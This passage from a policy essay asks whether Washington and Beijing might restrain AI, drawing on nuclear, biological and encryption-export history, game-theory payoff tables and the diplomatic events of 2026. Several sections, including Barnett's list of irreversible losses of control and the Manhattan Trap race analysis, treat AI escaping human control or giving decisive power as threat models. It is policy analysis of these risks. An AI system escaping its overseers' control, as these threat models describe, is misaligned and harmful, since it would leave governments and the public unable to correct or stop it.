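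The countries could also slow the decline in catch-up time by limiting their chip purchases during the pause. In the game, catch-up time shrinks because computing grows, so it would stay constant if computing did. Limiting purchases would be a much larger sacrifice for companies that want more chips to serve their customers.

Gan chose the payoffs as illustrations, so 18.9 months is not a forecast for any real treaty. The game also assumes that passing the other side's frozen model is decisive by itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. This kind of cheating would achieve nothing if all that mattered was who reached the most advanced AI first. Gan also leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider a main reason arms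 control is rare.

A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three. A government that feared an irreversible defeat would probably insist on much more monitoring, which would make the agreement end sooner.

### Which losses of control are permanent?

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Barnett asks how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. The agreement Barnett imagines would forbid training runs above a certain size, gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. Countries could still use existing models.

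This plan targets training because training is far more visible than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but the finished model can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, roughly what an ordinary portable drive holds. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch even small groups of chips. They could not confirm that a developer had deleted every copy, because training normally leaves copies on many machines.

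Barnett lists 15 ways in which the ability to restrain AI could be lost and judges how easily governments could reverse each of them.

| Barnett's judgement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Countries refuse inspections; AI companies gain too much political influence |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of chips; developers learn to train across many small sites; society comes to depend on AI |
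| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms improve; somebody trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

A country that refuses inspections this year may accept them after a frightening incident, but researchers will still know any better algorithms they have found by then. On this argument, a government that waits for political conditions to improve may find that controls are no longer technically feasible. Barnett doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return beforehand, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before a model exists what it will be able to do.

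Barnett therefore recommends cheap steps now, including tracking existing chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, and renting computing to small customers instead of selling them chips. A government could take these steps without first deciding that it wants a pause. They would be early measures, like the centrifuge secrecy of 1960.

Barnett's three categories are judgements, and some are open to question. An algorithm may be impossible to unlearn but still be of little use to someone without chips. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so losing track of one generation might matter less after several years if governments tracked the next. The argument for acting early is strongest for published weights, because nobody can take them back.

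Early action also has drawbacks. If governments concentrate computing in a few monitored companies, they give those companies and themselves more power over everybody else. Even if restraint is still possible, Washington or Beijing may not accept this arrangement, or want restraint at all.

### How the United States gave up on controlling encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War the US government treated encryption products as munitions, and companies needed a licence to export them. The United States led in both military strength and commercial software. The National Security Agency did not want foreign governments and criminals to have codes it could not break.

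In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, a method that lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, and published it. Home computers were too slow to make much use of it. By 1991 they were fast enough, and the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program that brought strong encryption to ordinary users. Copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators examined whether Zimmermann had broken the export rules, but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

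From 1992 companies could fairly easily export software with 40-bit encryption keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles the number an attacker must try. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key, which has 65,536 times as many possible values, in under three days.

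Falling computing costs undermined the policy by letting anyone with a home computer use strong encryption and by making the weak encryption that Americans could export almost worthless. Lengthening a key took the user very little extra computation but multiplied the attacker's work enormously. Foreign customers also had alternatives. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries.

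The government tried to find a compromise. In 1993 it promoted the Clipper chip, which would have given officials access to a stored copy of the key, but hardly anyone wanted to buy it. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control, and companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a similar way of recovering keys. In January 2000 the administration let companies export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review. It kept some controls, including restrictions on embargoed countries.

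Cheap computing was one of several causes. Software companies complained that they were losing sales, and online shopping and banking needed strong encryption to work safely. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel also ruled that the limits on publishing encryption code violated freedom of speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the court reached a final decision.

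In terms of the inequality, n_r, the number of holders under restraint, had risen almost to n_d, so the United States could no longer keep strong encryption from many people by refusing to sell it. G, the gain from letting the technology develop, had also grown, because American companies and citizens needed encryption themselves. As in the very cheap stage of the earlier example, the leading power gave up denial because the technology had become so cheap, and it did so without giving up anything of its own.

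Open-weight AI models match this case closely. They are software, people can copy them at almost no cost, and the great majority of users want them for harmless reasons. Several countries supply them, so an American ban on publication would mostly send users to foreign models. A fixed limit on training compute also has the weakness of the 40-bit rule, because technical progress makes the number outdated. Progress made the 40-bit products too weak to be useful, and it may make AI models trained below the compute limit strong enough to be dangerous.

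Unlike writing PGP, training the next frontier model takes chips and electricity in quantities that other governments can notice, and only a few factories make the best chips. A customer with a copy of PGP also had most of what he wanted and didn't need to replace it every few months, but a state competing at the frontier has to keep training new models, so its supplier keeps some influence over it.

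The harms differ too. Strong encryption made spying and police work harder, but it also protected people, including Americans, from attack. An AI model that can find software flaws may help its owner repair or exploit them. If such models help attackers much more than defenders, governments will have a stronger reason to maintain partial controls than they had in the 1990s. They would probably concentrate on the chips needed for training, since a ban on copying published weights would be about as hard to enforce as the one on PGP.

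## Would cheaper AI produce the same shift?

The prospect of cheaper centrifuges made the United States tighten its controls, while cheaper computing made it give up most of its controls on encryption. So falling cost alone can't tell us what Washington would do about AI. The historical cases suggest six other conditions that favour restraint:

- The weapon is worth little to the leader.
- The leader has something better to use instead.
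- The leader and its rival fear the same third parties.
- Outsiders can tell forbidden uses from permitted ones.
- The rival is willing to join.
- Each side can check on the other.

No past case met all six conditions. Nuclear weapons were extremely valuable to both superpowers in 1968, but this did not prevent a treaty that let them keep their own. In 1969 the United States could verify almost nothing about Soviet germ weapons, but it gave up its own because it hardly wanted them. The first two conditions therefore matter most for renunciation, and the third and fifth for joint denial.

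An agreement on AI could limit three things. It could limit what models do for users, for example by requiring developers to train them to refuse to help with smallpox. It could stop developers from publishing the weights of the strongest models. Or it could limit frontier development itself, by capping or halting large training runs. The United States is again the leading power in both senses.

| Condition | Limits on dangerous abilities | Limits on publishing weights | Limits on frontier development |
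|---|---|---|---|
| Low value to the leader | Yes for germ and chemical weapons, no for hacking | Partly | No |
| A better substitute | Yes for germ and chemical weapons | Partly, since companies can sell access instead | No |
| A shared threat | Strong for germs, weaker for hacking | The same, but China gains from publishing | Only if both fear losing control of AI |
| A clear line | Blurred | Clear, once both agree which models it covers | Possible, but the number soon dates |
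| A willing rival | Most likely here | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Workable checks | Partial, by testing models on sale | Good for publication, poor for theft | Possible while training needs huge data centres |

### What the leader would have to give up

The largest differences between the two cases are in ownership and customers. The programme that President Nixon closed in 1969 was small, belonged to the Army and had no customers, whereas private companies own most frontier AI and have a great many customers for it.

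*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A halt to frontier development would leave existing systems running, but their owners would lose the improvements they expect.

Falling prices make this sacrifice larger. A cheaper anthrax bomb would have attracted armies and terrorists, but not hospitals or banks. When AI gets cheaper, most of the new users are harmless, and some come to depend on it. In the inequality h(n_d − n_r) > G + E, a lower price can therefore raise both G, the leader's gain from developing, and the harm that restraint would prevent. In the middle stage of the earlier invented example, restraint prevented 100 units of harm, and G + E was 70. If the same fall in price had also raised G from 60 to 100, G + E would have been 110, and the leader should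 have kept developing. The period in which the leader is better off with restraint may therefore be shorter for AI than for a pure weapon, or may never come.

Private ownership adds a political difficulty. Nixon could order the Army to stop, but a president who wanted to halt frontier AI would need legal power over companies whose investors stood to lose a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes how investors reacted in January 2025 to DeepSeek's cheap R1 model. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about $589 billion in market value in a day. A government halt might well alarm investors more.

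Competition for capital also makes it hard for one company to hold back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and set up a company with capped profits in 2019. In 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, which removed limits on how it could raise money. Dasdan thinks AI companies might all be better off if they slowed down together, but each gains by carrying on while the others stop.

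Private ownership still allows some kinds of restraint. In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department was enough to make Anthropic switch off two models. Companies that sell access to their models might even welcome a ban on publishing weights, because it would remove cheap competitors. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, suggest that governments find restrictions on AI companies tempting because a president can impose them alone and the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. That makes limits on particular models or on publication more likely, but it is a much weaker reason to expect a general halt, which would stop every company from improving its main product.

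The leader also lacks a substitute for frontier AI as a whole. The United States had nuclear weapons to fall back on in 1969, and by 1991 its conventional forces could deter a gas attack. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the best response to a sophisticated AI is a better AI, which is plausible at least for defending computer networks.

The position is different for some AI capabilities. The United States has already renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, so it loses almost nothing if commercial models refuse to help people make them. Hacking is harder to restrict because defenders need the same ability as attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. A rule that stopped models from finding such flaws would also keep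 software owners from using models to repair their products, and the US government would lose a useful source of tools for its own hacking operations.

### A threat that both governments fear

The case for joint denial doesn't require AI to be worth little. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can compete with each other and still share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. They propose that states track advanced chips, guard the weights of dangerous models and build in safeguards against misuse. As Toner points out, they treat these measures separately from the race between great powers. A government could accept the measures without slowing its own AI work.

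The political scientist James Fearon partly supports this view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He doubts that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, would let a state attack a well-prepared nuclear power and escape retaliation. Such an attack would be enormously complicated, nobody could rehearse it realistically, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. Fearon worries more that individuals and small groups could make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. If he is right, the case for joint denial is stronger, because a lead over China is worth less than many people suppose and the spread of AI to small groups is more dangerous.

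Some American and Chinese experts already talk in these terms. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by participants in unofficial talks between the two countries on AI and security. Kyle Chan proposes common rules on what models should refuse to do, so that a criminal can't switch to the more permissive country's models. He also wants the governments to share information about attempted misuse and to set up a hotline, in case a group disguises an attack on one country as the work of the other. Zheng Lefeng agrees that the two should cooperate against misuse, but says "the objective is not to constrain each other's AI development". The essays don't commit either government, but they suggest that joint denial is easier to discuss than a halt.

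Bad relations need not prevent such a deal, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed. After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, President George H. W. Bush secretly sent envoys there to keep the relationship going. The American and Chinese governments both want a monopoly of force at home, so neither has an obvious reason to let private groups acquire weapons of mass destruction.

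The shared threat is stronger for germs than for hacking, though. An epidemic can cross any border, so h, the harm from each new holder, is high for both Washington and Beijing. A cyberattack can be aimed at one country, and governments carry out such attacks themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets, with roughly four successful intrusions. Beijing may therefore see cheap AI hacking as an opportunity as well as a danger. Washington may too, since it has long valued its own hacking tools.

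The two powers would also need other countries to join them, because Zheng warns that misusers would turn to whichever system had the weakest rules. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings collection, wants cooperation to help poorer countries build their capacity rather than shut them out of the technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar offer of civilian nuclear technology. But a generous offer of useful AI models could also give misusers what they need, as the CIRUS reactor did for India.

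### Telling forbidden AI from permitted AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they explain that military and civilian AI look almost the same and that both armed forces and businesses use AI throughout their operations. Inspectors who looked closely enough to distinguish military from civilian AI would probably learn military and industrial secrets.

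Their solution is a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Members might have to run it on separate hardware, for example, or give it a verifiable marking. Companies could have commercial reasons to join, such as winning government contracts or keeping access to a large market. The cartel might preserve the chance of later limits on AI in weapons. It would do little to stop a terrorist from using an ordinary commercial model, because the same file can be put to harmless or dangerous use.

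Dasdan takes a bleaker view and compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions:

- strategic value
- how far military and civilian uses can be separated
- verification
- damage to a state's reputation
- barriers to entry
- substitutes
- the time available to act
- whether economic and military motives coincide

AI ranks worst on all eight. The comparison is fair on substitutes and reputation. Leading in AI brings prestige, which nerve gas did not, and AI development has no taboo like the one against gas.

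But the score of eight out of eight overstates the difference. Strategic value, separability and the mix of motives all partly reflect the same fact, that AI is useful in business as well as in war. The comparison also mixes features of old and new models. Last year's abilities have low barriers to entry, but the extreme strategic value belongs to the most advanced systems, which few organisations can afford to build. Frontier development costs hundreds of millions of dollars by Dasdan's own figure.

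Dasdan treats chemical and biological weapons as verifiable because making them requires observable facilities. Yet the Soviet Union hid a biological programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Michael O'Hanlon, writing for Brookings, says that a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention has "proven elusive", and he expects similar trouble with AI. Dasdan also calls AI unobservable because it is software, but this overlooks the data centres needed for training. It is still difficult to tell what those data centres are used for.

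The time dimension has another weakness. Dasdan notes that nuclear arms control took from 1942 to 1968 and chemical arms control from 1925 to 1993, and concludes that governments had decades of warning. But we can't tell from the time governments took how much time they had. Nixon's review of biological weapons took about six months.

A limit on publishing weights would be the easiest to verify, since anyone can see whether a company has put a model online. Agreeing which models are too dangerous to publish, and keeping that list up to date, would be harder. A ban also wouldn't prevent theft, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* doubts that companies could protect their models from a well-resourced state. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that once a strong model can run on someone's own machine, nobody can detect its misuse or enforce its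 safeguards. Any check on a model's abilities therefore has to come before publication.

For frontier development, Barnett suggests that Washington and Beijing start by telling each other where their main data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. Each would then have some evidence about the other before it had to accept any limit. Such a list would also help anyone planning to sabotage the data centres, so both governments might leave out the most important entries.

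### Would Beijing join and keep its word?

Dodge and Hochberg think China would join an AI agreement for bad reasons. They expect it to cheat, because American law would bind American companies while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese ones did not comply. They compare this to Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating during the Cold War. They also point out that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so a rule that slowed everyone would help it catch up.

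The secret Soviet germ weapons programme supports the first argument, but the United States had given up little there. It would lose far more if it stopped developing frontier AI and China secretly continued, so the argument is strongest against a limit on frontier development. But Moscow worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, largely because it did not want West Germany to have them. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that China would take part only as far as it saw an advantage. A deal to keep pathogen design out of terrorists' hands could plausibly offer one.

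They would rather have the United States move as fast as possible and deny China and its partners chips, manufacturing tools, cloud computing and skilled people. Much of their case for this is in a section that they say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote and they edited. The section calls meaningful verification "almost impossible" and cites leaks in current export controls. For instance, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. But these leaks would also weaken American efforts to deny China chips. If governments can police chips well enough to keep them from China, they may also be able to count them to verify an agreement.

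Denial can slow Chinese companies, but it can't stop them from publishing the models they do build. Dodge and Hochberg believe that China releases open models in a way that damages the economics of leading American firms. If so, Beijing gains from publication and would want something in return for ending it, perhaps access to better chips. To keep strong models from third parties, Washington would then have to relax part of its denial policy towards China.

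Early nuclear history suggests when a rival might agree to restraint. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, looks at the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

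On this reasoning, China has little incentive to freeze the gap while it is behind, and the United States has little incentive to do so while it expects to stay ahead. Near equality would make the terms of a halt fairer, but it may also leave both sides unable to trust the agreement. Cheating would be more tempting, since in Gan's model of a pause a follower with as much computing as the leader catches up too quickly for inspectors to stop it at a reasonable cost.

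### Adapting instead of denying

Toner rejects indefinite nonproliferation as a defence against AI misuse. She imagines a world in which bomb-makers need less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and every landowner comes under suspicion. Controls in that world would become more intrusive and less effective each year. She expects the same of AI controls, because the cost of any given ability keeps falling.

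Toner would instead use the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Governments could help power companies improve their security, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and speed up vaccine production. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of some models and forecasting which abilities will come next. So she accepts temporary denial, provided people use the delay to prepare. She also exempts frontier development from her argument, and thinks chip controls could limit how many countries can build the largest computing clusters.

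In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. They warn that one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat it, and that the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences. Maintaining the policy might require licences for new models and perhaps limits on where researchers can work.

Kapoor and Narayanan take encouragement from software security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained a lot from these tools, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to AI to be painless, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids among the places with poor defences. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor,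 Bommasani and Narayanan repeated that resilience "must become central" and said they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

The best reply is that adaptation can also come too late. An attacker may use a new model on the day it appears, while a hospital may need years to replace old software. Toner accepts that the buffer could be too short, especially if several dangers arrive together. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government is not good at arranging. They think nonproliferation delays the spread of a capability by a few months at most, but even that could matter a great deal if defenders already know which flaws to repair.

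The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two and stop China from stealing American models. The main disagreement is then about how much freedom and money a short delay is worth, and whether anyone will use it well.

Adaptation also affects whether the leading power wants restraint. Better defences lower h, because each new holder of a capable model can do less damage. If they work well enough, Washington may never come to prefer mutual restraint, and may not need to. But if defences fail in a serious attack, officials would probably raise their estimate of h quickly, as they did after Iraq used gas.

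### Fear of the technology itself

A government might also stop for a reason that has little to do with spread. Those who want the United States to race for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task) usually assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this assumption and argues that it makes the race self-defeating.

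If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, rivals would have good reason to attack a project to build it before it was finished. If its makers lost control of it, they would face a system able to defeat the strongest armies, including their own. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to override elections and courts. A race makes these dangers worse by rewarding haste and secrecy.

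Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

An example with invented payoffs shows how they differ. Suppose each state gets 5 from mutual restraint. If only one state builds a superintelligence and it stays under control, that state gets 8 and its rival gets −5. If both build one and control holds, each gets 1. If anyone loses control, both states get −20. For simplicity, the chance of losing control is the same whether one state races or both do.

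| What happens | Payoff to one state if the chance of losing control is 5% | Payoff if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| It races alone | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Its rival races alone | −5.75 | −8.0 |
| Both race | −0.05 | −3.2 |

If d, the chance of losing control, is 5 per cent, racing is better whatever the rival does. At 20 per cent, racing is better only if the rival also races. Racing alone is worth 8(1 − d) − 20d, which falls below 5, the value of mutual restraint, when d is above about 11 per cent. Two governments that agree on everything else could therefore still disagree about whether to race, because one puts the danger at 5 per cent and the other at 20. Nobody knows how to measure the danger. Even at 20 per cent, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 65 per cent likely to do the same, so it still needs some way of checking what its rival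 is doing.

Fearon's doubts about AI and nuclear deterrence weaken this argument along with the case for racing. If superintelligence gives nobody a decisive advantage, rivals have less reason to attack the project, and the winner gains less. Katzke and Futerman direct their argument at people who believe in the decisive advantage, and it has much less force for anyone else.

They also expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the civilian economy, which would make an agreement easier to verify. That might be true of a secret government project like the one that built the atomic bomb, but it is less convincing if companies reach superintelligence by improving the models they already sell. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) agrees that no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI, but suggests that governments may find it more feasible to channel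 AI's development than to restrict what it can do.

Cheaper AI would make this kind of halt harder to keep. While only the United States and China can attempt superintelligence, each has one main rival to trust. If costs fell until twelve other countries could try, and each was independently 95 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all twelve would do so would be about 54 per cent. That is below the 65 per cent needed in the example.

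## The signals that would show a shift coming, and what they read in late 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time, while both governments moved to tighten controls on AI technology. A government might do both because it is coming to prefer mutual restraint, because it wants to stay ahead of its rival, or because it is protecting its companies. The historical cases help somewhat in telling these motives apart.

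### Six signals from the historical cases

In those cases, six kinds of behaviour preceded or accompanied restraint. Some are weak evidence because they require a government to give up very little, so one that doesn't intend to hold back can do them too. The table starts with those that require the least sacrifice.

| Signal | Historical example | What it costs | What it would look like for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
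| Officials name third parties as the main danger | In 1960 John McCone told Congress that the Soviets were not his worry about centrifuges | Almost nothing | The president's advisers say that criminals with cheap models worry them more than China does |
| Both rivals restrict the same exports | Washington and Moscow accepted the same nuclear export guidelines in 1975 | Lost sales and annoyed customers | Both governments stop their companies from publishing models above the same level of hacking ability |
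| Talks set limits and not only communication | In 1990 the two superpowers agreed to stop making chemical weapons | The freedom to do something useful | An agreed cap on training runs, or a list of tasks that no model on sale may help with |
| The leader withholds or forgoes something it could have | Nixon gave up germ weapons in 1969 | The capability, or the income from it | The US government shelves a model that its own agencies could use |
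| The military stops defending the capability | The Joint Chiefs barely argued for germ weapons in 1969 | Money, and a tool that commanders may want later | The Pentagon tells Congress that it can manage without a particular kind of AI |
| The leader accepts inspection of itself | International inspectors watched the United States destroy its chemical weapons | Secrets, which it cannot take back | Foreign inspectors check what an American data centre is doing |

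The order is rough, since how much a government gives up by sending a signal depends on how useful the weapon is. Nixon lost little by giving up germ weapons, but an American government that shelved its best AI models would lose a great deal. Silence from the armed forces is also useful evidence, because commanders know a weapon well and usually want to keep it. If they stop arguing for it, G, the leader's gain from developing it, is probably low.

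Joint denial, such as a deal to keep dangerous models from terrorists, doesn't require all six signals. American generals kept defending nuclear weapons throughout the 1960s, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require inspections of the United States. If the last two signals were absent, that would therefore be evidence against a coming halt to frontier AI, but not against joint denial.

It also helps to look at who loses access. An American rule that shuts out China but not American companies is denial aimed at the rival. If foreigners can still pay to use a product but cannot get the technology behind it, the motive is more likely commercial. Mutual restraint requires both governments to accept a limit on themselves. On that basis, the main events of 2026 look like this:

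| Date | Event | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|
| May | Beijing summit, with a promise of talks about non-state actors | A step towards joint denial, but only in words |
| September | Agreement on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | Better communication |
| 16 October | China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies | Mostly denial and commercial protection, with some concern about misuse |
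| 10 November | Speech by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent | Better communication, alongside open competition |
| 16 November | Tighter US chip rules | Denial aimed at the rival |
| 19 November | Shenzhen understanding on military decisions | Mutual restraint, but only on use |
| Early December | DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights | One company's restraint, perhaps partly commercial |
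| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI withhold methods of attacking cryptography | Temporary denial to almost everyone |

### Who do the two governments say they fear?

During the Beijing summit, Bessent, who leads US talks with China, said the discussions would produce best practices to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Semafor quotes him calling the two countries the "AI superpowers". An official who wanted joint denial would talk like this. But *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China, and said this lead was why Beijing was interested in talking.

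In June Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November he said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. So Bessent mentions non-state actors when he explains why Washington is talking to Beijing, but names China when he ranks the dangers. McCone ranked them the other way round in 1960. The easiest signal to send, a change in how officials rank the dangers, is therefore only half present in Washington.

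Chinese officials seem to have been thinking mainly about the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model on 7 April as the turning point in restarting the talks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Beijing at first suspected American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. She says it then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

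The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with government meetings who said officials feared Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. Beijing was worried that one strong rival had the capability, which is close to the opposite of the diffusion argument's worry that many weak actors would get it.

Lee still thinks the worry gives China a real incentive to support common practices on misuse and crisis communication. After the September summit, the Chinese government said that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". But a government that mainly fears American hacking may want access to American defensive tools, or limits on how Washington uses its own, more than it wants to cooperate against criminals. So far China has not gained that access. Anthropic shared Mythos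 with a group that grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries to help them repair their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander note that none was Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

### Both countries tightened exports, but not the same ones

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, which critics had identified as a gap in the earlier controls. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence.

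The chip controls were meant to deny chips to the rival. They did not limit what American companies could build, and Washington did not ask Beijing to help keep the chips from anyone else. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that negotiators had kept chip controls out of their September talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting.

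Washington and Beijing have both restricted trade in the H200 without cooperating. Washington allows sales only under licence. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips because they are trying to build their own, and Lee says Beijing slowed earlier purchases out of fear of depending on American technology. Each government is trying to strengthen its position against the other. In 1975, by contrast, the nuclear suppliers agreed on common rules for what they would sell to third countries.

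China's export controls are harder to interpret. In June and early July 2026 its commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones. Officials also discussed treating the theft or leak of AI technology as an offence under the national security law. On 16 October the ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and large computing clusters. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) summarises the aim in its title.

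The proposal would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but foreigners could still use those models through websites, apps and APIs. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) points out that this could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding overseas while Beijing gains more oversight of technology transfers. Chinese companies could keep selling the service without handing over the means of copying it, which suggests that the proposal is meant to protect their commercial interests. It would also keep the technology from American competitors.

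The ministry gave misuse as one reason, citing systems that could write and modify malicious software by themselves and threaten critical infrastructure. The exemption for online access is consistent with that reason, because companies can still monitor their online customers. A government that wanted only to stop misuse might adopt much the same rule.

The treatment of open models is a better test, and the proposal is weak there. The controls would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, and exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. The rules would therefore not restrict a model like Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can already download. The public consultation was due to close on 15 November, with final rules to follow.

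Washington does not restrict open models either. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged them and described them as having great "geostrategic value". Neither government, then, restricts the export that matters most for keeping AI from non-state actors, so this signal is absent.

### Will Beijing stop its companies from publishing weights?

China could probably stop its labs from releasing open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that Chinese officials did not consider the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they allowed it. He thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. Some observers concluded that Xi had settled the matter in a July speech when he called for encouraging "open source and openness", but Webster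 notes that Xi went on to call for security, controllability and better measures against losing control of AI.

For now, openness brings China large benefits. Published models have put Chinese technology into companies around the world and brought start-ups attention, investment and talent. Publication also suits a country short of chips, because foreign users run the models on their own hardware. Cheap Chinese models also put pressure on the prices charged by the American companies that Washington's chip controls are helping to keep ahead.

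Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind. The strongest open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone trying to reach many Chinese people online has to get past identity checks and surveillance. He finds it more plausible that a hacking threat to Chinese interests would change it. The models may not yet have been good enough to pose that threat. An American and British government assessment in July rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models as significantly behind.

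If so, the real test will come when a Chinese company wants to publish a model about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. DeepSeek has started to prepare for that decision. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the company's December 2026 risk policy, which sets out three tiers for judging a new model. DeepSeek assesses cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control separately, so a model can be in the top tier for hacking and the bottom one for biology. The company must also test the model without the safeguards that protect its online service, since downloaded weights come without them.

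To illustrate the tiers with invented scores, suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the strongest model of any kind scores 80.

| Score of the new DeepSeek model | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| 55 | DeepSeek may publish the weights |
| 70 | It must first do more analysis, reduce the risks and get approval |
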